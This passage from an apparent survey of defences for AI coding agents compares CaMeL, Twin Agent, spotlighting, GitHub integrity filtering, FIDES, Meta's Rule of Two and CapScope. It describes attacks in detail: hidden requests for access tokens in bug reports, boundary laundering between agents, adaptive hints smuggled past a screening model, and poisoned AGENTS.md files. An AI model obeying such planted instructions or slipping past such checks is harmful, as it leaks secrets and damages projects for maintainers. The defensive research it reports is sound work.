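*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why coding is so difficult for these designs. A developer asks an agent to run the unit tests and fix the failing ones. The general steps are obvious in advance, but the repairs depend on why each test fails. One failure may come from a loop that stops a step too early, while another may require changes to how several parts of the codebase share data. Each fix can also change which test fails next. A privileged model that has to write the whole program first must therefore plan repairs to bugs it hasn't seen.

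The planner could try to write a branch for every possibility, but such plans become large. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Xiang and colleagues add that nobody can list every error in advance, and that more branches give an attacker more opportunities to steer the agent. A planner also needs to know what each tool does. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied these designs only in simple environments with a small, well-defined set of actions. A shell is not such an environment, because a coding agent can use it to run almost any command.

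Much of this problem doesn't show up in AgentDojo, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) require this, and 20 of them involve GitHub. Undefended agents using three commercial models completed 52% to 60% of the tasks. Agents using CaMeL completed none with any of the four models in the main comparison.

The zero was almost guaranteed, because Li and colleagues selected tasks that an agent can't plan from the request alone. They also told the agents to carry on without asking the user for confirmation, a step that CaMeL's policies can require. So the zero doesn't show how often CaMeL would fail in ordinary work. But coding agents do many tasks that they can't plan from the request alone, and the objection holds for those.

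A good plan can also go wrong if the agent gives it a false value. In another example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a particular shop. The agent looks up the price online, where an attacker has planted a much higher one. A policy that checks only the recipient will approve the payment, because Joe is the right person. Similarly, an invented bug report can lead a coding agent to "repair" a security check that was working.

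Xiang and colleagues accept that agents have to revise their plans, and propose controlling the revisions. A language model would judge each proposed change to the plan or policy from a structured description, without seeing the raw text behind it. They concede that this gives no formal guarantee, and aim to make simple attacks fail and serious ones difficult. That is a reasonable aim, although the judge may sometimes need the raw text. If documentation tells an agent to switch to a new web service, a description of the switch may not reveal whether the documentation is genuine.

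### When one agent instructs another

An agent can also delegate parts of a job to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL's guarantee still holds when it does. They used three agents, each running CaMeL without any policies. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

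The first two agents followed their original programs. But the coordinating agent put the summary into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent, which treats everything in that sentence as its user's request. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the outsider. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted source is vulnerable to it.

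A coding agent that summarises an issue and gives the summary to a second agent as an instruction would have the same flaw. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into one part for trusted instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instructions, and the data keeps its tags when it moves to the next agent.

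They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, using five models and 949 attack attempts per model. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the attacks that succeeded without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so we can learn little from its results about what CaMeL adds. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering.

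The researchers measured the loss in performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in managing industrial equipment. Running CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Stronger models seem to write programs that handle more situations. Even so, most failures occurred because an agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data.

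### Attempts to fix bugs without reading the report

Researchers at Berkeley have tried to adapt the idea to coding by letting a little information through. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), a quarantined agent reads a GitHub issue and explores a copy of the project, but can report only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists. It reports the type of bug, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious places in the code. For each place, it gives the file's number in an index, the starting and ending lines, and a role, such as the probable source of the bug.

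A second agent, which hasn't seen the issue, uses this report and a clean copy of the code to write three possible repair plans. A judge that has read the issue then picks one, but can return only the plan's number. Finally, a privileged agent carries out the chosen plan. The researchers tested the design on 180 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of GitHub issues with tests that check each repair. Planted instructions to create an extra file never succeeded.

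This would stop the token request in the invented bug report, since an attacker can't express it as a line number. But a stranger could still use a false report to direct the agent to correct code, and Jacob and colleagues exclude false reports from their threat model. The quarantined agent also runs shell commands after reading the issue, so it needs an isolated environment with no credentials.

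Hu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, allow free text but keep it short. Their *Explore Agent* reads the issue and watches what the *Safe Agent* is doing. At each step it can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, such as where to look next. The Safe Agent does the work without seeing the issue, and another model screens the hints for signs of an attack. The researchers tested the design with GPT-5.2 on 232 bugs, adding instructions to write or delete a file to the issues.

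| Design | Attack | Bugs fixed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | Fixed | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Strict separation, with no messages between agents | Fixed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, with short hints | Fixed | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, with short hints | Adaptive | 62.5% | 4.7% |

The strict version fixed no bugs because nobody told the working agent what the bug was. With short hints, the agent fixed about as many bugs as the undefended agent, at roughly twice the cost. This is the best evidence so far that a coding agent can do its job without reading the issue itself.

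The trade-off is that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee. In the adaptive attack, the researchers first searched for short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent, then wrote issues telling the Explore Agent to copy them out. The Explore Agent always did so when tested alone. In full runs, malicious hints got past the screening in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those. When the researchers repeated the 11 cases five times each, none succeeded again, so an attacker would need some luck or would have to open more issues.

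Both designs treat the issue as untrusted and the repository as safe. In Twin Agent, the Safe Agent sees the full output of every command it runs, so an instruction printed by a doctored test or a malicious library would reach it directly. This may be acceptable when maintainers use the agent to fix bugs in their own code, but not when it reviews a stranger's pull request, where the code is the untrusted text. A quarantined model could read that code and report only line numbers and types of flaw, but an attacker might still cause it to omit a flaw.

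## The view that every input should carry a label of origin

Twin Agent treats every issue as untrusted and every file in the repository as safe, although a maintainer or a stranger may have written either. GitHub records which account posted each issue and whether a maintainer has merged each change, so the harness can look this up. People who favour labels of origin want the harness to attach this information to everything the agent reads, and to use it when deciding what the agent may see or do.

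Message roles can't serve as labels of origin because they show only the channel through which text arrived. With a label, an agent could distinguish an issue by the project's founder from one by an account created that morning. It could also distinguish a CLAUDE.md that the project has merged from one that an outsider has just added in a pull request, since Git's history shows whether the file has been merged.

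### Labels the model reads and labels the software enforces

In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described *spotlighting*, which puts the label into the text itself. The harness can place markers around the untrusted text, insert an unusual character between all its words, or encode the whole passage in a format such as Base64, which a capable model can still read. The system prompt includes an instruction never to follow commands in text marked this way. If the harness inserts a character between words, "run the script" might reach the model as "run^the^script". An attacker who guesses the closing marker can escape from the first method, but the other two change every word the attacker writes.

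Spotlighting is an *advisory* label, which works only if the model takes it into account, and researchers have since designed attacks that defeat it. With an *enforced* label, ordinary software outside the model checks the label and withholds the text or blocks the action, which works even when the model has been completely fooled. But the software can only apply rules somebody wrote in advance, whereas a model could weigh the same label alongside other evidence.

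### GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product that Noma attacked, enforces its labels through a feature called *integrity filtering*. This feature assigns every issue, pull request, comment and commit to one of five levels, which GitHub defines as follows.

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
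| Approved | Anything by the project's owners, members and collaborators, or by trusted bots; pull requests from the project's own branches; everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Anything by contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Anything by people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Anything by accounts that the maintainers have blocked |

The workflow's author sets a minimum integrity level with a line such as "min-integrity: approved". When the agent asks for the project's open issues, a gateway between the agent and GitHub works out the level of each issue and removes those below the minimum before the model receives the list. The gateway logs the author of each removed item and the reason for removing it, so maintainers can check whether the minimum is too high.

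Public repositories have had an automatic minimum level of `approved` since 17 March 2026, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), while private ones have no minimum unless somebody sets one. GitHub recommends `merged` or `approved` for agents that review or change code. It suggests `unapproved` for community triage, and `none` for jobs such as spam detection, as long as someone reviews the agent's output before anyone applies it.

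Maintainers can also move individual items up or down. GitHub Next gives the order in which the gateway applies these adjustments:

1. The author's relationship to the project sets the starting level.
2. If the author is on the project's list of trusted accounts, the item rises to approved.
3. If a maintainer has given the item an approval label, such as "human-reviewed", it rises to approved.
4. A thumbs-up or heart from a maintainer also raises it to approved.
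5. A thumbs-down from a maintainer caps it at a lower level, normally none.
6. If the maintainers have blocked the author, the agent never sees the item.

Suppose a contractor opens an issue. The issue starts at "unapproved" and rises to "approved" because the contractor is on the trusted list. If one maintainer then adds a thumbs-down, it drops to "none", and a thumbs-up from another maintainer won't restore it. Reactions count only if the workflow's author has enabled them. Maintainers can also choose refusal labels, such as "needs-security-review", which lower an item to "none" even if its author is trusted.

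None of these steps depends on an item's wording, so an attacker can't get past the filter by rephrasing a request or hiding it in an HTML comment. The attacker has to change the item's level or find a route the filter doesn't cover.

Some text can reach the model without passing through the gateway, which filters only what the agent fetches through GitHub's MCP server or command-line program. The gateway doesn't label web pages, test output or files already on the machine's disk. An issue title that a workflow pastes into the prompt also bypasses it. Scripts that prepare the job before the agent starts get a weaker filter, which applies the minimum level but ignores the lists of blocked users and refusal labels.

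Noma published GitLost four months after GitHub introduced the automatic minimum, and it is unclear why the minimum didn't stop the attack. The workflow may have used a lower minimum or received the issue as part of its prompt.

### The bug report at two minimum levels

The stranger who reported the spreadsheet converter's crash has no history in the project, so the issue's level is "none". If the maintainers leave the minimum at "approved", the gateway removes the issue, and the agent never receives the hidden request for its access token or the report about accented file names. The gateway would also remove an honest newcomer's report of the same bug, which would then wait until a person read it. An agent installed to sort reports from the public would lose much of its work.

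If the maintainers lower the minimum to none, the agent receives both reports and the filter doesn't protect it from the attack. Safety then depends on the model and on what the agent can do.

The unapproved level is a compromise. The maintenance workflow in GitHub's *Example* uses it so that the agent can see contributors' issues, but many people who report bugs have never contributed code, so the agent still wouldn't see their reports. An attacker could qualify by first getting a spelling correction merged. Someone who only wants to report a crash has much less reason to do that, so this minimum may exclude more honest users than determined attackers.

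Approval labels let a project keep the strict minimum and still use outsiders' reports. A maintainer reads each new issue and labels the safe ones, and the agent then tries to reproduce the bug. Reviewing the issues takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save. It also fails against the invented report, because the maintainer sees a polite description of a crash and approves the hidden comment along with it. GitHub's documented rules check only whether the label is present, so an issue would apparently keep its higher level even if its author edited it after approval. Anthropic's action already ignores text edited after the workflow starts, and GitHub could similarly cancel an approval when the text changes.

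A project could instead run two agents. A triage agent with a minimum integrity level of "none" would choose labels from a fixed list, and a repair agent with a minimum of "approved" would change the code. This is safe only if nothing the triage agent writes can influence the repair agent. GitHub therefore keeps agents' stored memory in a separate Git branch for each integrity level. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* calls this danger cache poisoning, in which a lower-integrity agent stores data that a higher-integrity run later uses. Cline's release job had much the same weakness, although the attack on it went through GitHub's general file cache.

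Issue labels need the same care. GitHub Next's example of approval labels includes "triaged", a natural label for a triage agent to add. If the agent could add it, a stranger might persuade the agent to put it on the stranger's issue, which the repair agent would then read.

### The rules for reading and writing

Integrity filtering is a simplified form of *information-flow control*, an established method for tracking both how trustworthy data is and how secret it is. Every agent and every resource, such as a file or an issue, has two sets of tags. Let $S_a$ and $I_a$ be the agent's secrecy and integrity tags, and $S_r$ and $I_r$ those of the resource. GitHub Next's two rules are then:

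$$\text{read if } S_r \subseteq S_a \text{ and } I_r \supseteq I_a$$

$$\text{write if } S_r \supseteq S_a \text{ and } I_r \subseteq I_a$$

The agent may read a resource if it has clearance for all the secrets in that resource and the resource meets the agent's minimum level of trustworthiness. It may write to a resource if that resource is allowed to hold all the agent's secrets and doesn't require more integrity than the agent has.

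In an example of these rules, the empty set represents the level none, {u} represents unapproved, {u, a} represents approved and {u, a, m} represents merged. Suppose an agent with the integrity tags {u, a} also has clearance for a private repository called payroll, so its secrecy set is {payroll}.

| What the agent tries to do | Secrecy tags of the resource | Integrity tags of the resource | Result |
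|---|---|---|---|
| Read a merged file in payroll | {payroll} | {u, a, m} | Allowed |
| Read a stranger's public issue | { } | { } | Refused, because the issue lacks u and a |
| Post an approved-level comment in payroll | {payroll} | {u, a} | Allowed |
| Post a public comment | { } | { } | Refused, because the comment can't hold payroll's secrets |
| Write directly to payroll's main branch | {payroll} | {u, a, m} | Refused, because the agent lacks m |

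Refusing the public comment would have stopped GitLost, but it is also a nuisance, because the rule applies even if the agent has never opened a payroll file. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, the gateway's code includes a more flexible mode in which the agent's tags change as it reads. Each read adds the resource's secrecy tags to the agent's (a union) and removes any integrity tags that the resource lacks (an intersection). An agent that starts with no secrecy tags and the integrity tags {u, a} can post publicly until it reads a payroll file. If it also reads the stranger's issue, its integrity set becomes {u, a} ∩ { } = { }, and it can no longer write to anything that requires u or a.

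### FIDES and labels that spread

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that Microsoft researchers built. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of the sources may read the result.

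Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains sales figures that Marco isn't supposed to see yet, and another is from Marco. Once the agent has read both, only people allowed to read both emails may read what it writes: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The software therefore stops the agent from sending its reply to Marco without asking Alex.

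This is deliberately cautious, since the reply might not mention the sales figures at all. FIDES gives a model's sentence the combined label of everything the model read, because it doesn't determine which parts of the context influenced the sentence. A summary of a stranger's issue is therefore still untrusted.

Software checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues propose a policy that allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and its arguments come from trusted data. Another of their policies allows the agent to send information only to people who are permitted to read it.

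Under these policies, reading one untrusted issue could prevent an ordinary agent from taking any consequential action for the rest of its session. FIDES avoids this by hiding some text from the planning model, as CaMeL does. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both systems as implementations of Willison's dual-model pattern. But FIDES hides only text that would worsen the context's label, and the planning model reads everything else and chooses each step as it goes. If it needs something from the hidden text, it can query a quarantined model or open the text, in which case the restrictions apply.

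FIDES also records how much information an answer can contain. A yes-or-no answer from an untrusted issue is still untrusted, but it gives an attacker only one bit of influence, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it. For the invented bug report, the planning model could receive a yes-or-no answer on whether the issue describes a crash on accented file names, and a false answer would waste only one test run.

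On the AgentDojo simulator, FIDES stopped every attack when Costa and colleagues enforced suitable policies. It also completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, than a basic agent under the same policies. With the policies switched off, FIDES's extra mechanisms reduced the share of completed tasks by 6.3%. Selectively hiding text therefore makes the agent fail a few more tasks, but when policies are enforced it more than makes up for this by preventing needless refusals. The 8% and 16% gains are relative to a restricted agent, so they don't show how many tasks an unrestricted one would have completed.

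The guarantee has two gaps. FIDES tracks data that moves directly into a tool call, but an attacker who can watch the order of the calls might still infer a little about what the agent read. The second gap matters more for coding agents: Costa and colleagues assume that user messages and the agent's configuration are trustworthy. A harness that delivers AGENTS.md as a user message would label it trusted by default, even if it came from an outsider's pull request. The agent could then follow a poisoned file even though FIDES enforced its policies correctly. FIDES allows other labels for such messages, so the harness could instead base the file's label on the branch it came from.

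### Leaks between repositories

Information-flow control should be able to stop the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated with the Pac-Man project. Microsoft's version labels the public issue as untrusted and the private repository's content as private. Once an agent has read both, the policy prevents it from posting anything publicly. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can continue without asking anyone. This is less restrictive than Invariant's proposed limit of one repository per session. Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental support for these controls to GitHub's Copilot CLI agent, though it doesn't yet cover all tools.

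GitHub Next acknowledged that integrity filtering couldn't prevent such leaks. The system tracked data from private repositories but didn't stop it from reaching a public page. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's manual from April, describes a partial check, in which an output channel accepts writes only from agents with matching secrecy tags. But if the agent may read all repositories, which is the default and the setting where a leak is most likely, the channel accepts writes whatever the agent's tags.

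GitHub released Agentic Workflows for general use on 28 October 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, cites other coverage describing new "enclaves" designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. This suggests that GitHub now blocks some of what it previously only tracked. How much it blocks in a given project is harder to say, because workflow authors can change many of the settings. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the read-only defaults and separate write jobs don't protect workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs.

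### What a label proves

GitHub Next also concedes that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter treats every comment the attacker posts from it as approved until somebody blocks the account.

Untrusted text can also acquire a high label without theft. A maintainer might paste a user's email into a comment, which GitHub would attribute to the maintainer. Dependabot, a GitHub bot that proposes updates to the libraries a project uses, copies release notes written by those libraries' developers into its pull requests. It's on the built-in list of trusted bots, so a stranger's release notes would be labelled as approved. FIDES could in principle handle this by labelling a text with everyone who might have contributed to it, but only if the software that copies the text passes that information on.

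GitHub's products treat merged code differently. Integrity filtering puts it at the highest level because a maintainer has accepted it. GitHub's MCP server marks committed code in public repositories as untrusted because outsiders can contribute it through pull requests, according to the documentation on pkg.go.dev. This suits the server's labels, which help prevent leaks, because an agent can still work on public projects when their code is marked untrusted. But the same labels would be unworkable under a policy that let only trusted data influence code changes, because an agent would become untrusted as soon as it read the code it had to repair. For such a policy, a merge is probably the best available evidence that code can be trusted, although its value depends on how carefully the maintainer reviewed the change.

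Even an accurate label of origin doesn't show whether the text is correct. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influences an agent's decision from information that supports it. A tool's output can cause an action without justifying it. Suppose a maintainer reports that a login check rejects valid users and asks an agent to remove it. The label correctly shows that the maintainer has the authority to request the change. But if the maintainer has misread the logs, removing the check would open the system to attackers, and the agent could discover the mistake only by testing the check.

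## The view that a fooled agent should be able to do little harm

A trusted account can post a bad instruction under an accurate label, and even a well-trained model occasionally obeys one. Some security engineers therefore assume that somebody will eventually fool the agent, and design for that case. If a misled triage agent can only add labels, the maintainers just have to correct them, but if it holds a token that can change the project, they may have to recall a release.

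### Treating the agent like an employee

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) starts from how attacks have changed. Early injections were direct orders, placed for instance in an edited Wikipedia article. The most effective ones now resemble *social engineering*, in which an attacker manipulates a person with a plausible story. One example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It followed up on restructuring materials that the recipient had supposedly flagged in a recent meeting, and listed a few tasks. One was to extract an employee's name and address, which the recipient's assistant should submit to a "compliance validation system". The email added that the assistant had full authorisation to do this. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

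A filter that sorts incoming text into malicious and ordinary would struggle with this email because it would need information about whether the restructuring was real and whether the company had such a system. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The filter would have the same difficulty with Noma's fake request from a head of sales.

Customer support workers already face this problem. They can give refunds, and some customers will lie or make threats to get one. The company trains its staff, but its software also caps how much they can refund, which limits the loss even if nobody finds out which customers lied. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the agent's position would be under, and building those for the agent.

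For ChatGPT, OpenAI looks for paths from a *source*, which lets an attacker influence the agent, to a *sink*, an action the attacker could use to do harm, such as sending information to a third party. According to OpenAI, the agent refuses most attempts to make it leak information from a conversation. For the rest, a mechanism called Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send out such information. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

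The comparison with employees is imperfect because a trick that works on one support worker may fail on the next, while copies of the same model will tend to fall for the same trick in every project that uses them. An agent therefore probably needs tighter limits than a person doing the same job.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging an agent by the most serious thing it can complete before somebody else has to make a decision. In its coding example, a developer asks an agent to fix a parser bug, and the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. The repository's rules should block those changes, and the agent can open a draft pull request but can't merge it. A fooled agent could still waste time or propose something harmful, but the proposal wouldn't reach production by itself.

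### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a test that a developer can apply in a few minutes. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally.

Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a job requires all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

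| Combination | Meta's example | How the developer removes the third property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit web addresses it made up itself |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's logged-in accounts |
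| B and C | An internal coding agent that changes production systems | The harness filters out data from untrusted authors |
| A, B and C | An email assistant that reads spam, can search the whole inbox and sends replies | Nothing removes it, so a spam message can have the inbox forwarded to the attacker |

An agent can also switch combinations partway through a session. It might start by browsing the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems. The untrusted text is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

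The triage agent in the invented bug report has all three properties, so under Meta's rule the maintainers would have to remove one or approve the agent's actions.

Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because it also covers agents changing things, whereas his own lethal trifecta covers only data theft. He also cited new evidence that developers couldn't rely on filters or training. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere had run adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

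But in a later addition to the post, he objected that the combination of A and C isn't safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to anything private. This matters a great deal for open-source software. A stranger could get an agent that repairs a public project to weaken a login check, even if the agent holds no secrets. Meta accepts that satisfying the rule isn't enough and presents it as a supplement to giving agents as few permissions as possible.

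The rule is also coarse, because adding a label and publishing a release both count as changing something. A coding agent that couldn't change anything would be of little use. A more precise limit has to specify which files an agent may change and which commands it may run.

### Permissions the model can't extend

CapScope, the system that Bouras and colleagues built, sets limits of this kind. Before any agent opens a file, it decides what the job may touch. It then gives each agent only the part of that access the agent needs.

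In their example, a developer asks for failing login tests to be fixed, and a doctored test prints an official-looking notice about replacing a signing key. A coordinating agent, the *orchestrator*, delegates running the tests to a *runner* and editing the code to a *patcher*. The runner reads the notice in the test output. The signing key is in an ordinary source file in the folder the patcher has to edit, so a single policy for the whole job would have to allow the change. CapScope can give only the patcher permission to write there. If the runner believes the notice and tries to replace the key with its editing tool, the harness blocks the edit.

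In CapScope, a capability is a pair $c = (e, \varphi)$, written $\text{Cap}[e, \varphi]$. The effect $e$ is Read, Write or Exec (running a command). The scope $\varphi$ is a true-or-false test on the arguments of a tool call. A capability covers a call to tool $t$ with arguments $a$ if the tool has that effect, $\textit{eff}(t) = e$, and $\varphi(a)$ is true. For example, the patcher's capability might have the effect Write and a scope that accepts any path inside the folder src. The harness works out where links lead before it checks a path, a step that was missing in the RoguePilot attack on Copilot.

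The harness stores each agent's capabilities outside the model's context and applies three rules.

The *mint* rule creates permissions:

$$D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{old}} \cup P(I_T)$$

Here $D$ is the ceiling for the whole job, and it starts empty. The trusted input, $I_T$, consists of the user's request and the names, but not the contents, of the project's files. The policy $P$ uses a separate language model call to predict from this input which files and commands the job will need, then ordinary code to check the prediction and convert it into capabilities. The harness adds these capabilities to $D$ and then freezes $D$. If the agent later needs something else, only the user can grant it.

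The *derive* rule narrows permissions when one agent delegates to another:

$$\Sigma_{\text{sub}} = \{\, r \in R : r \preceq c \text{ for some } c \in L \,\}$$

Here $R$ is the set of capabilities requested for the sub-agent, and $L$ is the limit on what the delegating agent may pass on, which for the orchestrator is the ceiling $D$. The expression $r \preceq c$ means that $r$ has the same effect as $c$ and accepts nothing that $c$ would reject. The harness drops any request that doesn't fit within the limit, and the rest become the sub-agent's store of capabilities, $\Sigma_{\text{sub}}$. An agent can therefore narrow "write anywhere in src" to "write to one file in src", but can't do the reverse.

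The *invoke* rule applies to every tool call:

$$(\Sigma,\ ctx) \to (\Sigma,\ ctx \cdot o) \quad \text{if some } c \in \Sigma \text{ covers } (t, a)$$

If the agent's store $\Sigma$ contains a capability that covers the call, the harness runs the tool and appends the output $o$ to the context. This step doesn't change $\Sigma$, so reading $o$ can't give the agent a new permission, no matter what the output contains.

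Like CapScope, CaMeL sets its limits before it reads anything untrusted. But CaMeL fixes the agent's whole program in advance, while CapScope restricts only what its agents may access, so they can still read a failing test, change their plan and try another repair, as debugging requires.

### 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing set of tests. They injected an instruction into one of five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file (a reusable prompt stored in the project), a comment in the source code or the test output. The instruction asked the agent to run one of the project's own utilities or write to a project file. These actions could be legitimate in another job but weren't needed for the repair. A marker on the disk showed whether the action took place.

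They compared CapScope with three alternatives, using the same model, Qwen3.5-flash, and the same team of agents for all four. They ran three trials of each combination, for a total of 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A standard list of forbidden paths and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
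| One policy written for the job and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The standard list made almost no difference because it blocked actions like deleting folders or reading password files, while the injected actions were ordinary project work. The tailored policy helped more, but every agent shared it, so an agent that read the injection could still use permissions meant for another agent.

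With CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness stopped it in all but three. In those three, the instruction was in AGENTS.md, which was tested in 15 runs. The orchestrator normally reads that file, and it decides what to ask of the other agents and which permissions to request for them. A bad instruction there can influence how permissions are assigned, although it can't raise the limit on them. The injected action never succeeded from the other four locations, but with only 15 runs each, the true success rate for each could still be as high as about 20%.

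Some permissions were also broader than necessary, such as access to a folder when the agent needed only one file. To find unnecessary permissions, *Aletheia* (2026) uses the sandbox's settings to remove a permission that a project's rules for agents request, then checks whether the finished software still passes its tests. If it does, the job probably didn't need that permission.

CapScope only slightly reduced the number of completed repairs. Of its seven failures, only two occurred because the initial prediction had left out a permission the repair needed. In two others, the runner found the right fix, but the fix never reached an agent that could write. The remaining three had passing tests but ran out of time. The slowdown was larger, partly because the model often repeated a refused request. A user who was present could have ended those attempts, but the researchers had switched off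 user approval.

These results are promising, but they come from small repairs, a single model and attacks that nobody had revised to beat CapScope. Predicting from file names what a job will touch would be much harder in a large migration, so the ceiling on permissions would have to be loose or the user would face frequent requests. An attacker might also use the file names themselves, because the model that predicts the permissions reads them and a stranger who opens a pull request chooses some of them. Bouras and colleagues left that attack out of their tests.

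### Agents that can only ask

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies a similar principle to jobs that run without a user. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a design that assumes an attacker may take complete control of the agent. The agent runs with read-only permissions. To add a label or open a pull request, it records a request, and a separate job with permission for that kind of action carries it out after the agent has finished.

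The workflow's author declares in advance which kinds of request the agent can make. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists the default limits for each run, such as one comment, one new issue and five calls to add labels. A fooled agent therefore can't flood a project with comments, and it can't close an issue unless the author has declared that output. If the author declares nothing, the agent can still create one issue by default.

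Before the requests take effect, ordinary software removes secrets and unwanted links, and a second AI agent looks for leaked credentials and malicious code. The second agent reads material produced by the first, so an attacker might fool both. OpenAI's guide for enterprises says that advisory checks of this kind should never be the only protection against something that must not happen, and this system has other protections.

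The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with restricted access to the machine. A firewall lets it contact only the domains on an approved list. GitHub wanted agents to have no access to secrets, so the credentials for GitHub and for the model stay in separate containers that forward the agent's requests. This protects the model's key from theft, but any program in the agent's container can still send requests that use the key, so an attacker could run up a bill.

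Isolating the agent in a container conflicts with its need for compilers and other tools, which are installed on the machine outside the container. GitHub therefore lets the agent read the machine's files but not change them, and hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes further limits on code changes. The agent's pull requests are drafts by default and don't start the project's automated tests, so its code won't immediately run in a job that has credentials. The system also blocks changes to AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, dependency lists and the workflow files themselves, unless the author allows them. A misled agent therefore can't easily leave instructions for the next one. README.md is also protected, so an agent asked to add an architecture diagram to it would need an exception.

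### The bug report under these limits

Suppose the maintainers of the spreadsheet converter run their triage agent this way, let it read strangers' issues, and declare labels and comments as its only outputs. When the workflow passes the issue to the agent, GitHub's software turns the hidden HTML comment into plain text in brackets, so the agent still receives the request for the access token. Suppose also, as the worst case, that the agent obeys everything it reads.

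The agent runs the project's script, sees the crash and requests the label "bug", which a separate job adds. It then looks for the access token but can't find it, because the token is in another container. The agent can post one comment, and the attacker might influence its content, but it won't contain the token. If the maintainers don't need replies from the agent, they can leave comments out of the declaration so that it can't post any.

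If the stranger attached a script, the agent might run it inside the container. The container would hold no token, and the script could contact only approved domains. CapScope would block the stranger's script if the only script permitted under the maintainers' request was the project's reproduction script. It would also stop the agent from overwriting the reproduction script with its editing tools. But CapScope doesn't check whether an allowed shell command writes its output to a file, so a sandbox would have to keep the reproduction script read-only.

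CapScope would be less suitable for adding the label. It checks only how a command begins, and GitHub's command-line program uses the same command to label an issue and to rewrite its description. Permission to label would therefore probably include permission to edit the description, and in Aikido's test an agent published credentials by making such an edit. GitHub's separate output for labels is better because it lets an agent label an issue without also letting it edit the description.

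### Misusing what the agent is allowed to do

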